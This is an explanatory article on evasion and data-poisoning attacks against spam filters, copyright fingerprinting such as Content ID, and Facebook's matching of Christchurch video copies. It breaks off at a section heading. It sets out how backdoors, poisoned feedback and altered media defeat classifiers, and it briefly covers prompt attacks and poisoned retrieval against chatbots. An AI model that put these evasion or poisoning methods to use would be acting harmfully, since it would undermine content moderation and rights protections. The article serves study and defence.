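# Evasion and Data Poisoning of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems: Video Filters, the Tay Chatbot and Later Cases

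## What are evasion and data poisoning?

Evasion and data poisoning are two ways of deliberately making a machine-learning system fail. In evasion, an attacker changes an input, such as an email or a video, so that a trained model gets it wrong, but the model stays the same. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters the examples from which the model learns, so that it learns something the attacker wants. Systems open to the public are the most exposed, because anyone can send them an input and many learn from what the public sends. Spam filters were an early target of both, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on them.

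### Training, scores and thresholds

A programmer could write a spam filter by hand, as a list of forbidden phrases. With machine learning, the developers instead collect examples, say several thousand emails that each carry a label, "spam" or "not spam", and a training procedure searches for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. In symbols, training picks the function $f$ that minimises

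$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an email, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$, the "loss", is a number that measures how wrong the answer was. The function that comes out is the model. Using it on new emails is inference, or "test time" in much of the research literature. A model that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or not spam, is a classifier.

Many classifiers produce a score, which the system compares with a threshold, the level at which it acts. According to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, in the documentation for the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, the filter tests each email against a set of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and labels the email spam if the total reaches the threshold. The default is 5.0, which the documentation calls "quite aggressive". It advises internet providers to choose something like 8.0 or 10.0.

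Lowering the threshold blocks more legitimate mail (false positives), while raising it lets through more spam (false negatives). The developers' page *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a setting at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives, since most people mind losing a real message more than seeing an advertisement. This is sensible, but it means that even a well-run filter lets some spam through.

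All of this assumes that next month's emails will resemble those in the training set. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. If it holds, a rule that works on the old emails should work on the new ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an opponent can break the assumption by controlling some of the training examples or some of the inputs that arrive later.

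### One message, two attacks

A hypothetical filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total is at least 4. "Prize" has a weight of +3, "wire" has a weight of +2, and most words have a weight of 0. A message that promises a prize in return for a wire transfer scores 5, so the filter blocks it.

To evade the filter, a spammer adds "meeting" and "Thursday", which weigh −1 each because they appear mostly in honest mail. The total drops to 3 and the message passes. The filter has not changed, so the original wording still scores 5 if another spammer sends it. The evader has to disguise every message, and as Barreno and colleagues note, an obfuscated advertisement may sell less, which limits how much a spammer can usefully change.

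Now suppose the filter retrains every week on user reports. The attacker uses many accounts to report messages about prizes as "not spam". At the next training, the weight of "prize" falls from +3 to +1. The original message, unchanged, now scores 3 and passes for every sender, including spammers who had no part in the attack.

| Case | "Prize" | "Wire" | Added words | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
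| Original message | +3 | +2 | none | 5 | blocked |
| Evasion | +3 | +2 | −1 and −1 | 3 | passes |
| Poisoning | +1 | +2 | none | 3 | passes |

Poisoning has a wider effect than evasion but is harder to carry out. Enough false reports have to reach the training set before the spam campaign starts. If the developers discard the reports or never retrain the filter, the attack fails.

The clearest way to distinguish the two attacks is by what the attacker controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary for the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this approach. An evader controls the input at inference, while a poisoner controls some of the training examples and perhaps their labels, as with the false reports. A poisoner doesn't need to control the labels. For example, a malware author can submit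 files to a service that collects samples and let antivirus software label them, and the files may still mislead the classifier that trains on them. Someone who can edit the model's internal numbers directly has a different and stronger power, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

People can evade a system even if it doesn't process text or use learned weights. Video platforms compare uploads with fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that let a system recognise a copy even after some alteration. People can alter a copy further until it no longer matches, as happened with some copies of the 2019 Christchurch attack video on Facebook. Evasion is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of initially caught inputs that pass after someone alters them.

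A backdoor attack involves control of both the training data and the input. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a chosen trigger, and later puts the trigger into an input. In the invented filter, the trigger might be a nonsense word that the poisoning has given a weight of −5. Honest senders never use the word, so the filter behaves normally in tests, but a prize message that contains it scores 0. Gu and colleagues described the first published backdoor attack of this type in 2017. They added a small patch to the corner of training pictures, and an image classifier trained on them put pictures with the patch into the category the attacker had chosen.

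### Letting bad content in, shutting good content out

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants something bad to get through, which security researchers call a violation of integrity. In a violation of availability, the attacker wants the system to block good content or make so many mistakes that its owner switches it off.

Poisoning can make the hypothetical filter block legitimate mail without any false reports. The attacker sends obvious spam containing the words "meeting" and "Thursday", and users correctly report it as spam. The next training raises the score of each word from −1 to +2, so the filter gives a legitimate note about a meeting on Thursday a score of 4 and blocks it.

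Barreno and colleagues tried the same idea on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, in a laboratory experiment with archived email. They trained it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack emails making up 1% of the training data. Before the attack, the filter correctly labelled 97% of honest mail. When the attack emails in effect contained every possible word, it correctly labelled only 4.6% of honest mail and labelled 83% as spam. It labelled the rest "unsure", the category for messages that fall between its two thresholds. A more practical attack, using 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups, left 47% of honest mail correctly labelled.

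Meanwhile, the share of spam that the filter labelled correctly rose from 80% before the attack to 100% afterwards, so a developer who watched only that figure would have thought the filter was getting better.

Operators of such systems have their own names for the two aims. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview from Google's anti-abuse work, uses "model skewing" for poisoning that shifts the boundary so that bad content counts as good, and "feedback weaponization" for the abuse of user reports against legitimate content, such as a competitor's. Evasion mostly serves the first aim, getting bad content accepted. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks that used only inputs to a filter's learned component to deny service, and suspected that attackers who could not influence training had easier ways to cause an outage.

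The formal labels differ somewhat across the literature. Under the 2010 scheme, poisoning a filter to block one particular business email is a targeted attack on availability, because good mail fails to arrive. Vassilev and colleagues reserve availability for disruption of the service to its users in general. They classify poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs as an integrity violation, which would seem to include this attack. Asking whether bad content got in or good content was blocked is less ambiguous.

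### Change without an opponent

Data also change when nobody is attacking. Suppose a charity launches a raffle, and thousands of people start writing to each other about the prize and how to wire the ticket money. The invented filter blocks their mail at a score of 5. It has made a mistake, possibly a serious one, because the mail no longer resembles its training set, but nobody has evaded or poisoned it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave out failures that no adversary caused, such as plain inaccuracy.

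The distinction between ordinary change and poisoning matters because the natural remedy for the first, retraining on fresh data, can expose a system to the second. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it on recent sensor readings because normal readings drift as the plant runs. An attacker who can add false readings to the retraining data can teach the software to accept the signs of a later attack as normal.

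Models are most exposed to poisoning when they learn online, updating continually from the data they receive in use. (Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a standard example of poisoning, but it is not entirely clear whether it learned this way.) In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues warned that a gradual attack on such a system may be hard to detect, and they calculated how much effort one would take against a deliberately simple detector. The detector treats each observation as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, accepts points inside the sphere and flags those outside. Then it adds the accepted points to its training data and recalculates the average.

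An attacker who wants the detector to accept some distant point can keep supplying points at the very edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the goal. Each one drags the average a little way over. The drag gets weaker as points accumulate, since a new point moves the average by one radius divided by the number of points so far. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points, moving the sphere by $D$ radii takes at least

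$$N\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that comes to roughly 1,700 to move the sphere by one radius and 6,400 to move it by two. So a long clean history protects the detector, and the cost rises exponentially with the distance. The model is generous to the attacker in one way: it assumes that no honest data arrive during the attack. Real detectors are also more complicated than a sphere, so the formula is best read as an illustration of why history helps.

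### What the attacker knows

The evader in the invented example had to know that "meeting" and "Thursday" weigh −1. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Few outsiders have such knowledge of a commercial service, and researchers study these attacks mainly to find out how badly a system could fail against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, perhaps a score or only whether a message arrived.

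The term "black box" can overstate the attacker's ignorance. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on and what kinds of changes might affect it. Someone attacking a spam filter, for example, can guess that it checks the words in a message.

An attacker who lacks access to the target model can use a transfer attack, which involves building a substitute model, finding an altered input that fools it, and then using the same input on the real system. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their categories. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when the programmer John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on feedback from the one under attack and using it to find words that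 would get spam past the original.

### Where the two-way division comes from

Theorists had considered hostile training data long before anyone spoke of poisoning. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit in work that dates back to 1988: if a learner has to keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$, then in general it can't tolerate an attacker who controls a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples. For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. (Vassilev and colleagues list this work among early cases of evasion, which looks like a slip, since the theorem is about corrupted training examples.)

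Practical work on evasion followed in 2004 and 2005, when several groups showed that spammers could get past statistical filters with a few well-chosen changes, such as adding "good words" typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli date the field from these papers. They wrote partly to correct a belief that it began around 2014, when the discovery that tiny changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks brought the subject wide attention.

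A 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley put training-time and test-time attacks into one scheme. It called attacks that alter the training process through the data "causative", and attacks that only probe or analyse the finished model "exploratory". The scheme also classified attacks by whether they violated integrity or availability, and by whether they aimed at particular inputs or at any that would work. These three distinctions give eight classes of attack, though the paper treated the last distinction as a matter of degree.

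The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" have mostly replaced "causative" and "exploratory". The match is imperfect, because exploratory attacks also included attempts to discover how a model works or what it was trained on, which NIST now classifies under privacy. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, defined the field of the same name, which it still called "emerging", and applied the causative/exploratory scheme to online learning.

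In October 2019, NIST published a first draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues. It replaced the draft with a new series in 2023, and the current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, was published in March 2025. For predictive systems such as classifiers, the current edition still divides attacks by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment, and adds privacy attacks.

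For generative systems, which produce text or images, the 2025 edition keeps poisoning as a heading but replaces evasion with attacks through the prompt. It also adds a new aim, misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. These attacks resemble evasion because they change the input and not the model. The same is true when someone plants false text on a web page and a chatbot fetches that page while answering a question (retrieval). The answer may be as bad as if the text had been in the training data, but the attacker has changed only an input.

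## How do video platforms recognise copied material, and can the matching be fooled?

A copyright filter on a video platform checks whether an upload contains a recording that is already in a reference library. This task is narrower than spam filtering, which requires judging new messages. The platform computes a fingerprint for each reference recording and each upload, then looks for matches. Because the filter only compares fingerprints, it treats a lecture and a wedding video the same way.

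Matching finds only copies of works that someone has registered. If a studio never submits a film, copies of it will pass. Newly made videos will also pass, so platforms use classifiers as well to detect nudity, violence and abuse. A new song that imitates a famous singer's voice may not copy any existing recording, in which case the library contains nothing to match it against. YouTube now also detects simulated singing voices, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

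### Exact and perceptual hashes

The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from all the bytes of a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and in practice different files never do, so a match is close to proof that two files are identical. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a copy can go unrecognised even when no one is trying to evade the system. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes the same weakness in signed records of a file's origin, which no longer match the file once its bytes change. Resizing, a screenshot or a platform's own processing of uploads is enough to break the link.

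A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One example is PDQ, which Meta developed and which companies use to share lists of known images. PDQ first reduces the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which removes the colour and fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. It keeps the broad patterns and records each one as a 1 if it is stronger than the median or a 0 if it is weaker, which produces a 256-bit hash.

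To compare two pictures, the system counts the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. If the bits were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of them. A recompressed copy might differ from its original in only a few. The operator chooses the largest distance that still counts as a match.

One open method for matching videos, vPDQ, hashes individual frames and matches two clips by the share of frames that have a close counterpart in the other clip. Another, TMK+PDQF, combines information from all the frames into one description of the clip.

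Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies tested 21 image-matching methods on a library of 98,985 product images. Nearly all the methods still worked after images were compressed, resized or changed in colour. The hashes did badly when the geometry changed. After a moderate crop, the hash PDQ never ranked the right original first. Cropping moves everything within the frame, so the wave patterns change even though a person sees the same picture. Neural networks did much better on cropped images. DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, still found 91% of them, and SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies, found 98%.

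Every method had trouble when the copy filled only part of a larger picture. When the image was placed inside a screenshot template, the best network found 18% of the originals and the hashes found none. These methods describe the picture as a whole, and most of it no longer comes from the original.

### Audio fingerprints

The best-known audio method comes from Shazam, the app that names a song from a few seconds of sound. Avery Wang published it in 2003. It works as follows:

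1. The program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and loudness as brightness.
2. It keeps only the peaks, meaning the points that are louder than everything around them.
3. It pairs each peak with a few nearby peaks. The two frequencies and the time between them form one hash.
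4. It looks up each hash in an index of the reference library and counts the matches that line up in time.

Suppose an upload uses a song from its one-minute mark onward. A hash at second 5 of the upload matches the reference at second 65, and a hash at second 9 matches at second 69. The difference is always 60 seconds. Accidental matches have scattered differences, so the program counts only the hashes that share the same difference. If there are enough of them, it reports the song, even when most of the hashes are missing.

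Peaks are a sensible choice because noise or a voice-over adds new peaks but leaves many of the song's loudest ones in place. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, audfprint, an open-source program of this kind, found the right track in 88% of cases when other music played over it at equal volume. However, a change of pitch moves every peak to a new frequency, so the hashes no longer match, although a listener recognises the song at once.

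### Tolerance and false matches

A system that accepts a larger distance or fewer matching hashes catches more altered copies, but also more uploads that merely resemble something in the library. Setting a spam filter's threshold involves the same trade-off.

The size of the library makes this worse. If it holds $N$ items and an unrelated upload has an average probability $p$ of falsely matching each one, the expected number of false matches per upload is

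$$N p$$

With ten million items and a $p$ of one in ten million, each unrelated upload would produce one false match on average, which would make the filter useless. Reducing that to one false match per hundred uploads would require a $p$ of one in a billion. Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure a rate that low even with their large test set.

When $p$ was tightened from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$, the small version of DINOv2 detected 57% of altered images, down from 61%. Two 64-bit hashes stopped working altogether, because they produced so many near matches that even an identical hash was no longer strong enough evidence of a copy.

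Most of the false matches came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. When the researchers treated such variants as separate items, detection by the small DINOv2 model at a fixed false-match rate fell from 63% to 19%. Duplicates in a music collection caused a similar drop. A filter's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many near-copies and duplicates are in its library, and a better fingerprint can't fully make up for them. A second check that compared local details of the two pictures didn't help, because near-copies share those details.

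A copyright filter has to require a closer match than a song-recognition app does. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) that an app's developers can assume the user is playing a known song, so a wrong guess does little harm. Most uploads to a video platform match nothing in the library, and a wrong guess may stop people from posting their own work. Requiring a closer match to avoid such mistakes makes the filter easier to evade.

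### YouTube's Content ID

Content ID, which YouTube launched in 2007, is the best-known system of this type. Rights holders supply reference files, and YouTube compares uploads with them. A 2014 patent by Google employees describes a system that first looks for the same recording and, if it finds no match, compares melodies, which could catch a new performance of a song. YouTube keeps the details of the current system secret.

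A match normally leads to a claim on the video. The rights holder decides in advance whether to block the video, take the advertising revenue or just track the views. A claim is not a "strike" against the uploader and usually doesn't affect the rest of the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. When a match is uncertain, the system can queue the claim for review, as YouTube explained in its first copyright transparency report in 2021.

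TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarises the latest of these reports. Content ID handled 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, or about 79 per second, up 14% from the year before. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to the system, and 4,454 of them used it. These rights holders chose to collect the advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims. So for most music, an uploader who gets past Content ID gains the advertising money or avoids a restriction, and the video might well have stayed online anyway.

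Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. The low dispute rate is not an error rate, because creators may leave wrong claims undisputed. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that they are afraid to dispute claims because they might lose their channels. According to YouTube's *Transparency Report* for late 2023, a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time. The 67% may therefore include some claims that were correct.

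The system may identify a recording correctly but attach it to someone who doesn't own the rights, so a wrong claim doesn't necessarily mean that the fingerprints failed. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to see how Content ID responded. They found the technology advanced and looked for the problems in the institutional arrangements around it. They did not set out to test disguised copies, and YouTube's figures don't cover them either. Its transparency report counts the claims that the system made, so it omits copies that got through.

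Uploaders change the speed or pitch of a song, filter the sound, talk over it, crop or mirror the picture, or put it inside a frame. Many aren't trying to evade detection, since sped-up songs and captioned clips are popular in their own right. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (Singh, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites the spread of manipulated music on platforms like TikTok as a reason to build better fingerprints. Developers can train or design a system to tolerate the common alterations. Saadatpanah and colleagues studied alterations calculated to defeat the fingerprint.

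### The copyright-detection experiment

The three researchers, all at the University of Maryland, released their work in 2019 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. They couldn't see inside Content ID, so they built a substitute based on the Shazam method.

The original method finds peaks with a fixed rule that involves no learning. The researchers rewrote it as a small neural network. One layer smoothed the sound, a second computed the spectrogram, and a third step marked a point as a peak if it had the largest value in its neighbourhood. The network produced fingerprints in much the same way as the original, but the researchers could now use the standard tools for attacking neural networks, which calculate how a slight change to each part of the input would affect the output. A slight change usually leaves a yes-or-no list of peaks unchanged,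 so the researchers replaced the list with a smooth measure of how well two fingerprints agree.

They could then state the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_t |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $\delta$ is the change, and $J$ measures how closely the altered recording's fingerprint matches the original's. The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the change at any moment $t$, so the song stays recognisable.

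They first ran a white-box attack against their own network. On a scale where the signal runs from 0 to 1, a maximum change of 0.012 removed 90% of the hashes, and 0.038 removed 99%. They described these changes as unnoticeable to people. A real system could still recognise the song after losing 90% of the hashes if its threshold requires only a few matches.

This attack could succeed by moving each peak very slightly, but such small movements might not affect another system. The researchers therefore designed the transfer attack to move the peaks further, which required larger changes to the sound.

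The researchers tested altered music on Content ID and on AudioTag, a free music recognition service. The paper reports results for 30-second extracts from two hits, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". Each extract was altered in two ways. The "default" version mainly removed identifiable frequencies, while the "remix" version also pushed the fingerprint towards that of another piece of audio. The researchers thought the remix sounded more natural. Both services recognised the unaltered extracts, but neither recognised the altered versions.

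For comparison, they added random noise until each service failed to recognise the song. The figures below are the largest changes to the song at any moment, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Service | Calculated change (both versions) | Random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 | about 3 |

Random noise of the same size was less effective, so the attack exploited something about how the services work. The researchers suspected that AudioTag used a method similar to their substitute, because AudioTag was much easier to fool than Content ID.

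But the altered songs sounded different from the originals, though anyone could still recognise them immediately. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) call the changes that fooled the commercial systems "audible but significantly smaller than a random baseline" in the abstract of the published version. In the 2019 version, they described the noise used against AudioTag as not easily noticeable, but called the changes needed for Content ID "quite noticeable". The inaudible changes fooled only the researchers' own network, not YouTube.

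On their project page, *Attacks on copyright systems*, the University of Maryland researchers say that "numerous" songs got through, but they don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed, so their success rate can't be compared with other work. They also say that they aren't audio experts and that a specialist could probably do better. They notified the affected companies before publication.

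The paper's biggest weakness is probably its choice of baseline. It compares the calculated attack with random noise, which peak-based fingerprints resist well, but not with changes to pitch or speed, which an ordinary uploader would be more likely to make.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tested ordinary alterations much more thoroughly, though on open systems. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026), Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues ran audfprint and two neural fingerprinting methods, GraFPrint and PTC, on recordings of 110 speakers, with 1,100 altered clips per experiment. When they lowered the pitch by half a semitone, audfprint matched 0.09% of the queries, GraFPrint 98% and PTC 93%. At a full semitone, GraFPrint still performed well, but PTC's match rate fell to about half.

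Singh and colleagues, most of them at the company SoundPatrol, tested how well programs recognise altered music. They took 10-second extracts from 1,000 songs and searched for them among 5,000 tracks. Averaged over eleven kinds of alteration, a Shazam-like program called Dejavu identified 49% of the extracts, and their best neural method identified 88%. The gap was largest for heavy compression (3% against 96%) and was also wide for changes of speed (25% against 96%). The neural method was weaker against some alterations, identifying 63% of the extracts when a filter left only a middle band of frequencies.

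Dejavu identified 91% of the pitch-shifted extracts, even with shifts of up to five semitones. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero result for audfprint, or with the way peak-based fingerprints work, and Singh and colleagues don't comment on it. The rest of the evidence suggests that shifting the pitch does prevent matching. Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that pitch changes defeated audfprint, along with Chromaprint (another widely used open program) and a neural music fingerprint. A network is robust to pitch changes only if its designers trained or built it to be.

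Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried the Maryland group's kind of attack on more systems. In white-box attacks, changes of at most 2 grey levels, which people can't see, evaded every learned method for all 100 test images. PDQ was harder to fool, but the attack success rate rose from 22% at 2 grey levels to 97% at 8. This supports the claim in the first half of the 2020 paper that attackers who know the fingerprinting method can usually defeat it with changes that nobody notices.

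Transfer attacks, which are designed against some systems and tried on others, had mixed results. The researchers calculated image changes against three networks together, then tested them on other methods. The changes evaded several close relatives of those networks, but only 10% got past the winner of a 2021 copy-detection competition, and none got past PDQ. In audio, the researchers altered 60 tracks to evade CLAP, a network that describes the general content of a sound, and succeeded with all of them. Chromaprint still recognised every altered track, and audfprint missed some only when the added noise was loudest.

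This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because CLAP works very differently from a peak-based fingerprint. The Maryland researchers had built their substitute to resemble a method the industry was known to have used. Together, the two studies suggest that a transfer attack works if the substitute is close enough to the target, and that an outsider can't rely on having such a substitute.

Simple edits were often more effective than calculated noise. Small changes of pitch or tempo defeated the audio programs that had resisted the noise. In video, attacks on two neural methods evaded both for all 30 clips but failed against every hash-based method, though a slight crop typically defeated those. The video figures are only indicative because the test used few clips and its thresholds accepted 3% to 7% of unrelated queries as matches. Still, no video method withstood both a small crop and a white-box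 attack.

The neural methods that coped best with ordinary alterations were also easier than PDQ to trick into false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to make an unrelated picture match a chosen item in the library, which could get legitimate content blocked or credited to the wrong owner. With invisible changes of at most 4 grey levels, they succeeded for 87% of pictures against the competition winner and 60% against SSCD. Against PDQ they succeeded for only 6%, even with changes four times as large. They attribute the difference to the way learned fingerprints change smoothly as the picture changes. This makes the fingerprints tolerant of edits, but it also lets an attacker steer them step by step towards a target.

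None of these later tests involved Content ID. The 2020 paper shows that calculated, audible changes got two songs past it at the time, but it is unknown whether they would today. YouTube has had years to change the system, and neural fingerprints could have closed some of the gaps in the Shazam method.

TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* covered a 2025 investigation by the research firm Adalytics, which found unauthorised copies on YouTube with more than 250 million views in total. They included Disney's new "Lilo & Stitch", which over 200,000 people had watched. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. These figures don't measure how often altering a video defeats the matching. Some of the copies may have been altered, but others may have had no reference file to match, or the rights holder may have found them and decided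 to leave them up.

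## Why did copies of the Christchurch attack video get past Facebook's filters?

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's classifiers for violent content failed to flag the live video, though not because of evasion. Its matching system then let through about 300,000 copies of the recording in a day. This second failure was partly due to evasion, but it is unclear from Facebook's accounts how much.

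Most of the known figures come from two posts Facebook published within a week of the attack, *Update on New Zealand* by deputy general counsel Chris Sonderby and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* by vice president Guy Rosen.

### The live broadcast

The broadcast lasted about 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first report came 29 minutes after it started, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. A user of the forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

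Even the first report didn't get urgent attention. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about videos that had just ended only if the person reporting chose "suicide" as the reason, and this person had chosen something else.

Rosen explains that Facebook needed many thousands of examples to train a classifier. The company had many examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but very little footage of a shooting filmed by the gunman. Such footage also looks a lot like a video game. If the classifier had flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might have missed the real attack among them. Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos (2019), told Congress in June that machine learning works much better where there are massive sets of good and bad examples, as there are for spam.

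A leaked internal review from June 2019 supports this explanation. According to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, the review found that the stream had scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence and that Facebook's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast. Engineers then collected police bodycam footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational and simulated shootings, which allowed Facebook to flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds. The improvement is hard to judge because Gizmodo doesn't report how many harmless videos the new system flagged. Facebook Live also missed some later shootings, including that of the retired police officer David Dorn in 2020.

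The gunman did not need to disguise the video to fool Facebook's classifier, because its training data included too few similar videos. Facebook did not suggest in either of its explanations that he had tried to.

### Two kinds of altered copy

Facebook could check the copies, unlike the original, against a known video. It fingerprinted the original so that its systems could automatically remove visually similar videos. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them.

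The copies varied more than Facebook's system could handle. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct variants, and a spokesperson quoted in The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019) said that Facebook added each video it found to an internal database. A new variant could therefore get through until Facebook noticed it. Hundreds of thousands of copies got through, but only hundreds of variants were known, so many people must have posted versions that someone else had made.

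Rosen attributes some of the variants to "a core community of bad actors" who kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Other people altered the video unintentionally by filming a television or computer with a phone, or by recording their own screen. Websites that wanted visitors re-cut the footage into new formats. Some people who shared the video admired the killer, while others were curious or wanted to condemn him.

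Rosen doesn't estimate how many copies came from each group. That would be difficult, because a screen recording changes the picture in the same way whether the person who made it wanted to beat the filter or just didn't know how to download the file.

There is some evidence that accidental changes mattered a lot. Many of the copies showed the same browser bookmarks toolbar as the copy posted on 8chan. So one of the main sources for later copies was itself a screen recording, which Sonderby says was a harder type of copy to detect. Kazempourradi and colleagues also got poor results with screenshots, although they tested still images and much newer software.

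Megan Squire's *Digital Threat Report*, written for the Southern Poverty Law Center, describes her team's search of more than 20 platforms using commercial matching software from the company Pex. The search found 12,246 copies from the day of the attack, 43% of them on Twitter. Most copies from the first days were close to the original, though some were shorter or carried a news channel's logo. This suggests that most people who shared the video made little effort to disguise it. But the software could only find copies it recognised, and it would have missed the uploads Facebook blocked, so the search can't show how common evasion was among the 300,000.

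### What does the 20% figure mean?

Of the 1.5 million copies that Facebook removed on the first day, 300,000 had passed the upload filter, or about 20%. This is not the filter's true miss rate, because it leaves out copies that Facebook never found. If there were $U$ of those, the share of all uploads that got through was

$$\frac{300{,}000 + U}{1{,}500{,}000 + U}$$

The share would be 25% with 100,000 undiscovered copies and 40% with 500,000. Nobody knows the number of undiscovered copies, $U$, so 20% is best read as a minimum.

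Facebook's total mixes altered and unaltered copies, so the share that got through doesn't measure how often altered copies evaded the filter. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 million of the 1.5 million copies were unaltered and the filter blocked all of them. It would then have missed 300,000 of the 500,000 altered copies, or 60%. Repeated attempts also distort the figure, because someone who tried to upload the same blocked file ten times may have added ten to the count of blocked uploads.

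Some of the 300,000 copies may have got through because people uploaded them before Facebook had fingerprinted the original, so the filter had nothing to match them against.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of how many people saw them. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) noted that Facebook hadn't disclosed how long the copies stayed up or how much users engaged with them.

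### Audio matching and shared fingerprints

Filming a screen changes the picture a lot but may leave the soundtrack recognisable, so Facebook began using an experimental audio-matching system to find copies that its visual system had missed. Rosen doesn't say how many copies the audio system caught.

Audio matching produced many false matches because the gunman played music during much of the attack. When Squire searched for the recording, the software returned over 50,000 unrelated videos that used the same songs, and her team had to remove them from the results. A platform that blocked every audio match would have taken down many unrelated videos.

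Facebook also shared more than 800 variants with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that began with four members in 2017. Sharing matters because a video that one platform removes can return from another in a new form. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how its database works:

1. A member finds terrorist or violent extremist material on its platform and computes a fingerprint.
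2. If the material meets GIFCT's criteria, the fingerprint goes into the shared database. The member doesn't share any user data.
3. Another member computes fingerprints for new uploads and compares them with the database.
4. If there is a match, that member reviews the upload and decides what to do under its own rules.

A match doesn't automatically remove anything. This protects platforms from each other's mistakes, but the same video can be banned on one service and allowed on another.

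Before 2019, the database covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After Christchurch, GIFCT extended it to footage that attackers filmed or streamed of their own violence. At the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items, and 90,772 of those fingerprints were labelled as Christchurch material. This is not a count of versions of the video, since the database averages about six fingerprints per item.

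The protection also depends on which companies take part. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but only some had connected to the database or were connecting to it. X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, left that year.

Members may also make only limited use of matching. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required several companies to explain their methods. Google answered that, between April 2023 and February 2024, YouTube matched only exact copies of known terrorist material, even though Google runs Content ID, which shows that better matching was available. Exact matching would have been little use against the 800 variants. Telegram compared uploads with material it had removed, but didn't use outside databases such as GIFCT's.

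### The copies that stayed online

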